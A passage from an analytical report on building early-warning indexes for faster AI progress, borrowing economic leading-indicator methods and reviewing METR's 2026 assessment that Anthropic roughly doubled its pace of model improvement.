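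Vague definitions can also make a trigger useless. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider slow scenarios if AI "substantially" automates more than half of AI research. At Anthropic, the share in August was 26% if only AL4 counts as substantial automation, and more than 90% if AL3 counts too. A planner who hadn't chosen a level beforehand could argue either that the trigger had been met or that it hadn't.

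### What outsiders can see

For most of these signals, outsiders can see only the less informative part.

| Signal | Visible from outside | Usually known only to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip sales, new data centres | Size and purpose of each training run |
| Money | Funding rounds, reported revenue | Budgets for individual projects |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from released models | Results of experiments with new methods |
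| Research automation | Job advertisements, published indices | Work records, compute used by internal agents |
| Staff reports | Published summaries | Full answers and who gave them |
| Milestones | Public demonstrations and tests | Abilities of unreleased models |

Seventeen of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to reserve more of their advanced coding and research systems for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected internal use thought companies would want to keep their advantage over competitors and save scarce compute for their own research. Others pointed out that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. If companies hold models back for longer,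 public scores will arrive later and internal signals will become more valuable.

Outside evaluators can help, but companies may limit what they publish. METR was free to give its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

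The worry about revealing research methods is reasonable, but it applies less to summary figures such as the capital share or the hours researchers spend on coding, which reveal little about how to train a better model. For the more sensitive metrics, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests confidential reports to governments, possibly published as industry-wide averages. An average would protect individual companies, but it could hide a shift that began at only one of them. If one of five equally weighted companies doubled its pace while the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 20%.

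## How can early signals be weighted into one index?

None of the signals in the previous section is reliable alone, but an average of several may be, because their errors tend to cancel out if they are at least partly unrelated. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several leading indicators in real time, and think comparing imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure. Economists have worked on the same problem since late 1937, when Wesley Mitchell, Arthur Burns and their colleagues drew up a list of leading indicators for the American economy. They started from 487 data series, according to *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1989).

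### How economists build a leading index

The Conference Board, a business membership organization and think tank, publishes the Leading Economic Index for the United States. The index has ten components, including working hours in manufacturing, new orders and consumer expectations. According to The Conference Board's *Calculating the Composite Indexes*, the calculation starts with each component's monthly change, usually as a percentage. Dividing that change by the component's normal volatility keeps volatile components from dominating the index. The adjusted changes add up to the index's growth rate, apart from a small correction that gives the index the same long-run trend as an index of current economic activity.

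The Conference Board's *Updating the Composite Indexes* works through the calculation for one month. Average weekly hours in manufacturing fell from 41.8 to 41.4, a change of −0.96%. With a weight of 0.278, this component took 0.27 percentage points off the index's growth. The other components more than offset that, bringing the total to +0.09. After a trend correction of −0.03, the index rose by 0.06%, from 105.2 to 105.26. Weekly hours have a large weight for one of ten components because they normally change so little.

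The OECD has published similar indexes since the 1970s. It requires a series to have an economic reason to lead the business cycle as well as a record of doing so (Gyomai and Guidetti, 2012, *OECD System of Composite Leading Indicators*). The OECD prefers long monthly series that appear promptly and need little revision. It looks for an average lead of six to nine months, and it avoids series that have missed past cycles or signalled cycles that did not occur. It also tries to balance series that cover early stages of production, respond quickly to demand, reflect expectations, or track outside causes such as monetary policy.

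The OECD then filters out the long-term trend and short-term noise, keeping movements that last between one and ten years. It subtracts each series' mean, divides by the series' average distance from that mean, and gives all the components equal weights. Gyomai and Guidetti point out that the division implicitly weights the series, because a raw series counts for more if it normally moves less. The two institutions therefore use nearly the same weights, although they describe them differently. The OECD does not tune its weights to reproduce past turning points, and Gyomai (2009), in the presentation *OECD Composite Leading Indicators*, called its approach robust and "non-optimizing".

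In 2012 the Conference Board replaced three of the ten components in its index because the economy had changed, and it recalculated the index's history with the new ones. The index's apparent record before 2012 therefore includes some hindsight.

An index also needs a rule for raising an alarm. The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* describes a recession signal that requires the index to have fallen by more than 4.2% over six months and most of its components to be weakening. The second condition prevents a sharp fall in one component from triggering the alarm alone.

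Stock and Watson wanted a clearer account of what such indexes measure. They assumed that one unobserved quantity, the state of the economy, makes many series move together:

change in a series = constant + γ × change in C + u

C is the state of the economy, γ is how strongly the series responds to it, and u is movement specific to that series. They estimated C from the movements shared by industrial production, income, sales and hours worked. Their leading index is a forecast of C's growth over the next six months, which makes clear what the indicators are supposed to predict.

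### The same steps for AI

An analyst could build a composite of early signals about AI in five steps:

1. Choose signals that have a plausible link to faster progress and come from different stages of development. Fix the list before checking how each signal behaved in past shifts.
2. Remove the trend. Compute grows every year, so only growth above the usual rate is informative. The usual rate, like the baseline in Anterola and colleagues' rule, should come from a fixed period.
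3. Standardize each signal by subtracting its normal value and dividing by its standard deviation in the same fixed period.
4. Multiply each result by a weight and add them up.
5. Set the alarm threshold before the new readings arrive.

The main difficulty is that many AI signals have only a few years or months of data, whereas the Conference Board's index starts in 1959. With eight quarters of data, an estimated standard deviation is typically wrong by about 25%, so a signal that seems to be 2.0 standard deviations above normal could easily be at 1.6 or 2.7.

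A signal that has hardly ever moved can outweigh every other signal when it does move. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led had normally varied by half a percentage point, the August figure of 26% would be about 50 standard deviations above normal. To prevent this, the analyst could cap each signal at, say, three standard deviations.

Some signals also change earlier than others. The OECD adjusts for this in its composite leading indicator by shifting the components in time so that their turning points coincide. Compute might lead capability by a year, while staff reports might lead it by a few months, so a composite should combine older compute data with the latest staff reports. But nobody has seen enough changes in the pace of AI progress to estimate these lead times well.

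### An invented example with four signals

The readings and weights below are invented. The readings are in standard deviations above normal.

| Signal | Reading | Equal weight | Contribution | Unequal weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research automation | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Tests of research skill | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
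| Compute | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Composite | | | 1.25 | | 1.40 |

To judge whether 1.25 is unusual, the analyst needs the composite's standard deviation. For n equally weighted signals with a correlation of ρ between each pair, this is √((1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n). If the four signals are independent, the composite's standard deviation is 0.5, so 1.25 is 2.5 standard deviations above normal. If each pair has a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation rises to 0.84, and 1.25 is only about 1.5 standard deviations above normal.

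If the noise follows a bell curve, a reading of 2.5 or more occurs by chance about once in 160 quarters, and a reading of 1.5 or more about once in 15. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would think the evidence was about ten times rarer than it is.

The choice of weights matters much less here than the correlation between signals. With the unequal weights, the composite is 2.6 standard deviations above normal if the signals are independent and 1.6 if they are correlated. But the correlation is hard to measure. An estimate of 0.6 from twelve quarters of data on two signals has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.87. If the average correlation could lie anywhere in that range, the equal-weight composite could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.4 standard deviations above normal. Using all six pairs of signals would narrow the range somewhat.

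Averaging also hides how widespread a change is. Four readings of 5, 0, 0 and 0 have the same average as those in the table, but the 5 could be a measurement error. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which proposes an index of AI autonomy, multiplies its components, so a zero on any one makes the whole index zero. That would be too strict for an early warning. Compute doesn't seem to have driven either recent speed-up, so a rule requiring every signal to rise could have missed both. Requiring most components to agree, as the Conference Board does, is a better compromise.

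### Five ways to choose the weights

| Weights | What they need | Where they break |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A sensible list of signals | A useless signal counts as much as a good one |
| By steadiness | Enough quiet data to measure the noise | A signal may be steady because it responds to nothing |
| Fitted to past shifts | Many shifts with known dates | With few shifts, the weights reflect coincidences |
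| Common factor | Several long, overlapping series | The common factor may not be AI progress |
| Expert ratings | People who know how the signals behave | Experts may share the same mistakes |

Standardizing already adjusts for how much each signal normally varies, but an analyst can also give noisy measurements less weight. The usual rule divides each signal's weight by the square of its standard error, so a signal with a standard error of 0.5 would count four times as much as one with a standard error of 1. For AI, this would tend to favour smooth series such as compute over staff reports, whether or not those series give any early warning.

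Common-factor weights can be estimated without any past shifts. Suppose signals A and B have a correlation of 0.72, A and C 0.63, and B and C 0.56. One common factor explains these figures exactly if its correlations with A, B and C are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The best estimate of the factor then gives the signals weights of about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16. A gets the most weight because it moves most closely with the others, but this doesn't show that it leads capability. The index would measure investor enthusiasm if that was what pushed up funding, hiring and published forecasts together.

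Stock and Watson also warn that with only three series and no useful pattern over time, a single factor can always reproduce the correlations, so a good fit is no evidence that the factor exists. They could test the single-factor assumption because they had four series and many years of monthly data.

Expert ratings need the least data. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) used a Delphi study to set a research agenda, but its procedure could be adapted to weight signals. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Fifteen of the 32 invited experts proposed questions and methods, and 12 then rated them from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

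Ratings like these may produce nearly equal weights. If experts gave the four signals in the example 4.5, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0, the weights would run from 0.30 to 0.20 and the composite would be 1.32 instead of 1.25. Asking experts to divide 100 points among the signals would force clearer choices. But experts have usually recognized shifts late, and their weights could reflect the same mistaken picture of AI progress.

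### Fitting weights to one or two shifts

Very different weights can fit two past shifts equally well, even though fitted weights look the most scientific because they are based on what happened. Suppose the four signals, in the order of the table, stood at 2, 1, 0 and 1 before the first shift and at 0, 1, 2 and 1 before the second. An analyst who wants the index to equal exactly 1 both times could put all the weight on research tests, put it all on compute, or split it evenly between automation and efficiency. With the current readings, these three options give an index of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.25, and the past data can't show which is right.

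Searching through many candidate signals makes this worse. Suppose an analyst examines twenty signals unrelated to AI progress, and each has a one-in-four chance of being unusually high before any given shift. If there has been one past shift, an average of five signals will seem to have predicted it. If there have been two, the chance that at least one signal seems to have predicted both is 72%. With six past shifts, the chance that at least one signal seems to have predicted them all is about 0.5%.

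Economists face this problem even with far more data. Stock and Watson chose their seven leading indicators from about 280 series. They first cut the list to 55, which still left over 200 million possible sets of seven. To test how much this kind of search overstates an index's accuracy, they ran it on 50 series of random numbers. In two trials, the chosen series appeared to explain an extra 6.5% and 10.8% of the variation in growth, although they had no predictive value. In another simulation, where many of the series were informative, the selected indexes seemed to explain 75% of the variation on average, but the true figure was 62%.

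*A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (Stock and Watson, 1993) later compared equal and fitted weights for the same seven indicators. It used each indicator separately to forecast growth over the next six months, then combined the forecasts. The table gives the typical error in percentage points of annual growth.

| Forecast | January 1962 to September 1988, used for fitting | October 1988 to August 1990, new data |
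|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 4.38 | 3.55 |
| Equal weights | 3.57 | 3.36 |
| Fitted weights | 2.78 | 3.70 |

The fitted weights did clearly better than equal weights on the old data but worse on the new data, where they were also slightly worse than assuming constant growth. This suggests that equal weights are better, but 23 months with only one downturn can't settle the question. When Stock and Watson combined 41 indicators, fitted weights did slightly better than equal ones in the 1990 downturn, with an error of 7.0 against 7.4. But the fitted weights' error on the old data was only 2.2, so their past record was far more misleading than that of equal weights.

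Stock and Watson blame the choice of indicators for their index's failure to forecast the 1990 downturn, not the number of fitted weights. The index relied heavily on interest rates, which had been good predictors of recessions that followed tight monetary policy, but the 1990 recession followed a different pattern. An AI index fitted to the 2024 speed-up could fail in the same way if the next shift has little to do with reasoning models.

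The dates of AI shifts are also uncertain, so the analyst doesn't know exactly what to fit the weights to. Epoch AI's interval for the 2024 break is so wide that a signal that rose in January 2024 could have come seven months before the shift or ten months after it. Ho and colleagues' detection method raises too many false alarms to supply more dates reliably. Some signals have no reading from 2024. With this little evidence, equal weights are the better default, and an analyst should depart from them only for a reason other than a good fit.

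### Counting one cause several times

Signals with different names can add the same information to an index more than once. For example, the share of code that AI writes, staff reports of AI use and a drop in the hours spent on coding could all reflect one decision to give staff a new coding tool. Including all three would give that decision three times the intended weight.

In the invented example, entering the research tests twice raises the equal-weight average from 1.25 to 1.40. The unequal weights gave the same result, but this increase comes from a duplicate, not a judgment about which signals are best. Averaging related signals within each group first, and then averaging the groups, removes the duplicate's effect. Grouping is especially useful before estimating common-factor weights, because near-copies can dominate them, as they can in principal component analysis. However, someone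 has to decide which signals belong together, and signals in different groups can still share a cause.

Adding more signals helps little when they are all correlated. If each pair has a correlation of 0.6, going from four signals to twenty with the same average reading would raise the composite only from 1.5 to 1.6 standard deviations above normal. Adding one signal with a different source of error would help more than adding many versions of the existing ones.

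### Why a published index invites gaming

A few AI companies produce most of the data on research automation, and they would know how an index used it. They could therefore influence the index more than any single company can influence an index of the whole American economy.

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards when the equal-weight composite exceeds 1.2, and it stands at 1.25, as in the example. A company could classify borderline tasks as work that people lead, lowering the automation reading from 1.5 to 1.2 and the composite to 1.175. The requirement would no longer apply, even though the research had not changed. A company seeking investment might do the opposite. With unequal weights, companies would also know which reading to manipulate for the largest effect. If automation had a weight of 0.4, the same change would lower the composite by 0.12 instead of 0.075.

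Sarma and colleagues say that AI forecasting lacks, among other things, benchmarks that resist gaming. They suggest tests with new questions every month and private test sets under strict access controls. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* also proposes using held-out tests and publishing the raw results beside the index. These measures would protect test scores better than they would protect company records, which need an outside audit.

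Keeping the weights secret would make manipulation harder, but it would also let the index's publisher change them to suit a preferred conclusion. Publishing the weights and having outsiders check the data would be better.

### Existing composites for AI

Several composite AI indexes measure current capability rather than predict it. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) includes one that combines the best published benchmark scores in seven fields. It rose from 0.52 in 2022 to 0.75 in 2024, but it can't change until the benchmark scores do. The OECD has developed nine scales that compare AI with human abilities, such as language and problem solving, and it links each rating to published evidence. Each scale has only five levels, so AI could improve much faster for some time without reaching the next one.

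One search of preprints found no composite of early signals that had been tested on past AI shifts, though it could easily have missed one. Testing matters because a composite can look sensible and still correlate with outcomes in the wrong direction. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) cites a reassessment of the Global Health Security Index, which scored countries' preparedness for health emergencies. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per person, and the relationship reversed only later.

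The Singularity Index is one attempt to combine data with expert scores. Caruso (2026) presented it in *Frontier Watch* in July as an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how far AI has progressed toward superintelligence. Experts score each of five areas: reasoning, the trajectory of capabilities, autonomy, AI's ability to improve itself, and computing infrastructure. Reasoning has the largest weight, but the announcement doesn't include the numerical weights or the method for combining measurements with expert scores. The publisher plans to release the median and the spread once at least ten qualified people have answered.

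Separate answers prevent experts from copying one another, but experts who read the same news can still make the same mistake. The same new model could raise the scores for reasoning, trajectory and autonomy, so the index is likely to count it more than once. A small panel also makes changes hard to detect. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the median of ten would have a standard error of about 0.06. If the next round used different experts, the index would have to move by about 0.17 for the change to be distinguishable from noise.

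Caruso acknowledges these limits, calling expert selection the main unsolved problem and early readings preliminary. He also discloses a financial interest, because the publisher sells a paid version of the analysis. A more basic problem for early warning is that the index measures how far AI has come. To anticipate a shift, it would need to weight self-improvement and infrastructure more heavily than reasoning, and a test on past data would need to show that those scores rose first, but the announcement reports no such test.

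## What did inside data show about the speed-up since October 2025?

Epoch AI's public index shows little sign of the speed-up that began around October 2025. The record-setting models on the index from September 2024 to June 2026 lie close to a single straight line. The best evidence of the speed-up comes from inside one company, Anthropic. In an assessment published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

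### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They wanted to know whether capability inside the company was growing faster, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether bottlenecks would stop it from going further. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it received, which included:

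- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- past gains in algorithmic efficiency
- training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents
- staff surveys and counts of new code
- about 15 interviews with key staff

The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

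METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic provided the underlying information and much of the help in interpreting it.

METR had reason to doubt that it would find a large speed-up. Progress normally gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, and it depends heavily on growth in compute, so a large acceleration would require some other input to grow very fast. After seeing the data, the team still disagreed, but most came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled.

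### A trend 1.9 times as steep

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anterola and colleagues used a baseline of 16.4 points a year for the same index. If that was the earlier pace, the new pace is about 31 points a year.

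That interval does not account for the analyst's choices. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no shift, to 2.9. METR is also less certain overall than the statistical interval implies, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Both ratios could also be right, because they have different baselines. For example, the best models from any developer might have been improving by 20 points a year and Anthropic's by 15. If both groups then improved by 28 points a year, the best models overall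 would be improving 1.4 times as fast as before and Anthropic's almost 1.9 times as fast.

A slow baseline would also exaggerate the speed-up, even without a comparison between companies. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the company's normal pace was 25% higher than METR measured, the estimated speed-up falls from a factor of 1.9 to 1.5. But the baseline begins in March 2024, about when the previous speed-up is thought to have started, so it excludes the slower years before that speed-up.

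AECI consists largely of tasks with easily checked answers, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to vaguer work. This could make the estimate too high, since models have done worse on tasks that call for judgment. But METR also found evidence that growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Anthropic's benchmarks are also running out of hard questions, so scores are least certain for the newest models, which matter most for detecting a recent change.

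### One jump or a lasting change?

Someone who looks only at released models can argue that capability jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Zvi was sceptical of this reading but considers it valid. Mythos Preview scored 16 points more on AECI than Claude Opus 4.5, compared with the 6 points expected at the old pace. As with the invented series in the first section, we can't tell from that score alone whether this was a single jump or a lasting change in pace.

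Starting from Mythos's score of 161, the old pace would give a score of about 169 six months later, while a pace of 31 points a year would give about 177. That eight-point gap is large compared with the usual margin of about 3 points on one model's score, so a few newer models could show which of the two readings is right.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. Zvi writes that a single jump no longer fitted the data once METR added these models to the chart.

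The newer models changed the estimated pace much less. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanied the model. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included data from newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models mainly added evidence that the faster pace had lasted beyond Mythos.

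### What caused it

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic's compute was still growing, but steady growth had also supported the old pace, so compute could explain the speed-up only if its growth had accelerated. The finding doesn't cover compute the company used for experiments or for running AI agents.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. If the 80% refers to the extra speed, progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raises that to 2 times. AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.7, the same figure Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report.

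Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is secret. Rodriguez gives the public part in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), arguing that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. This is a reasonable argument against any single event as the explanation, since one breakthrough would normally produce a jump and then a return to the old pace. It is weaker against a series of breakthroughs made by people rather than AI. Readers can't examine that possibility, but METR could, because it saw data on headcount and on which staff were responsible for progress.

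METR also believes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. That fits Anthropic's automation index, which showed Claude leading less than 1% of the company's research as late as February 2026. Even in October, AI mainly assisted researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon be able to.

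If AI is now the main cause, the faster pace is more likely to last, because each better model can help build the next. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

### Twelve times as productive

In October, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

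METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae reports that METR thought people had put little effort into their answers. METR's earlier trial had also shown that programmers can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster at all. The doubling is no more reliable than the estimates themselves, because a new model may change people's enthusiasm as well as their output.

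Even a correct estimate of how much faster individuals work wouldn't show how much faster the company progresses. If ten researchers can each design experiments 12 times as fast but share the same chips, most of the extra experiments will wait for chips. Under the three conversions in the section on early signals, a true 12-fold individual gain would make overall progress 1.6, 2.3 or 2.9 times as fast. Those figures span most of the range METR already considered plausible, so even perfect survey answers would not have narrowed it much.

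Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction and asks how productive researchers must be if progress has doubled. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from compute and from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
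2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where they matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. To keep up the new pace after several months, researchers need a larger boost than they did at the start, perhaps tenfold.

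Cotra finds the match with the staff's twelvefold estimate surprisingly good, though she stresses that her own figure is very uncertain. It depends heavily on the second step's assumption that output grows with the square root of labour. If output grew with the cube root instead, labour would have to increase by a factor of 8 to 27, before any allowance for harder discoveries. The calculation shows that a doubling of progress is compatible with a very large gain in individual productivity, but it doesn't confirm either.

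### What outsiders made of the same months

Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, written without inside access to Anthropic, estimated that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been able to increase reinforcement learning quickly while it used little of their compute, but that would get harder once it used a sizable share. This reasoning was sensible for the mechanism behind the previous speed-up, but it didn't address the possibility that another mechanism might take over.

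In spring 2026, Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies other than Google had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of 8-fold in 2026. The 2026 rate is based on only three months, so a small error in the revenue figures would change it a lot. Growing 8-fold in a year means growing 68% a quarter, and if the latest revenue figure were 10% too high, the true annual rate would be about 5-fold.

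Todd also recognized that the total could grow at a faster rate without any company speeding up. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, and Anthropic's share of the total was increasing. The made-up figures below keep both companies' growth rates constant.

| Year | OpenAI, 3.5-fold a year | Anthropic, 10-fold a year | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
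| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold |
| 2 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4-fold |

Todd's crucial question was whether Anthropic could stay near its tenfold trend after it accounted for most of the revenue. Three months of data was too little to tell, and revenue depends on sales as well as capability.

Anthropic had published a more direct clue by July, reporting that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) combined this with standard economic models and found that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. His result assumes that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code, which is doubtful, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right, doubling productivity would make overall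 progress only 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast under the same three conversions.

A modest speed-up was also roughly what informed outsiders had expected. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

### How much earlier did inside data speak?

Anthropic's August risk report is the best place to check whether inside data was ahead of public information, because it has a public and a private version. Publicly, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Benzinga notes that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below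 two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. That is technically less than two, but the difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

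| 2026 | Who | Evidence | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | *METR Time Horizons* | Public time horizons | Fast growth, likely to slow |
| Spring | Todd | Company revenue | Faster growth, partly from a changing mix |
| July | Kwa | Published code figures | Researchers more than twice as productive |
| August | Anthropic, in public | Internal data | Research faster, but by less than two times |
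| August | Anthropic, in private | Internal data | Just below two times, possibly more |
| November | METR | Internal data | Progress about twice as fast |

The readings aren't directly comparable, because Kwa estimated the productivity of researchers, Anthropic the effect of AI on its research, and METR the pace of progress from all causes. The private August estimate came about ten months after the speed-up began and twelve weeks before METR published a similar figure. The timing of access to models also suggests that insiders had a lead of about that length. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, and outsiders still could not test it in early November, three to four months later.

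A lead of about three months is therefore a fair estimate for evidence that the faster pace had lasted, but not for the first sign of a change. Anthropic published Mythos's AECI score in April, and Anterola and colleagues used it to calculate a pace 2.66 times their baseline. So outsiders had a noisy signal months before the August report, but they couldn't tell whether the faster pace would continue.

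Public information can't establish the true lead because Anthropic hasn't published a dated series of its internal estimates. Outsiders don't know what its researchers believed in January or April. The researchers may have recognized the shift well before August, or they may have been unsure until the summer, since the private report still leaned towards a lower figure. METR's investigation also took up some of the twelve weeks, and a company that regularly published its own figures would not need such an investigation.

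The delay mattered because Anthropic has a safety threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra summarizes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In the week of METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra thinks it already had. METR agreed in a companion document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

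Forecasters reacted to the inside data within days. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected AI to become able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They considered several kinds of evidence, but METR's assessment was the largest single influence.

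### Evidence that readers cannot check

Most of those forecasters could not see the evidence they were relying on. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

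In the statement reported by Chan and Huamani, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish worried that disclosing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and he also called those causes commercially sensitive. Publishing methods that competitors could copy might well make the risks worse, as he argued, but withholding commercially sensitive information protects the company whether or not disclosure would be dangerous. Readers can't tell which reason applied to a particular deletion.

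Zvi infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, since METR based its broad conclusion on more than the index. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. The redactions therefore hide material that other experts might have interpreted differently, including the evidence for AI's 80% share. The 1.9 figure is easier to assess because its method and interval are public, although outsiders can't rerun the unreleased models.

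Both organizations had interests that could affect the result. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and fast progress could attract investors, but crossing its own threshold would bring extra obligations. METR depends on companies for this kind of access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticized the redactions. Its criticism of the August report is some evidence of independence.

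A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgment without publishing Anthropic's methods. METR's data on unreleased models came only from Anthropic, so similar assessments of other companies would help show whether they had sped up as much. The 1.4-fold figure for all developers could mean that the others had sped up less, or that the models showing their fastest progress were still unreleased.

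## How should an early warning be scored and combined with expert forecasts?

One correct warning is weak evidence that a method works, because a method that reported a speed-up every month would also be right whenever one happened. Three measures describe a method's performance better. The *hit rate* is the share of real shifts that it reports. The *false alarm rate* is the share of periods without a shift in which it reports one. The *lead time* is how long before a reference date the warning comes. For AI progress, a useful reference date is the day forecasters changed their estimates, because a method can be valuable even if it detects a shift only after it has begun.

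Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures. Someone who never predicted a US recession would have been right in 88% of the months since 1971, according to *Which leading indicators have done better at signaling past recessions?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago (Kelley, 2019). Two speed-ups in AI began in the 16 quarters from 2023 to 2026, so a method that never reported one would also have been right in about 88% of those quarters.

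### Moving the threshold

An alarm threshold that is easier to cross catches more shifts and catches them sooner, but as with the CUSUM limit, it produces more false alarms. Kelley measured this trade-off for two recession signals. One is the yield spread, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds minus the rate on three-month ones. The other is the share of 17 indicators that have crossed their own warning levels. The last column follows from Kelley's rates and the share of months that fell in recessions, 12%.

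| Rule for predicting a recession | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield spread below 0 | 57% | 5% | 61% |
| Yield spread below 0.94 points | 88% | 19% | 39% |
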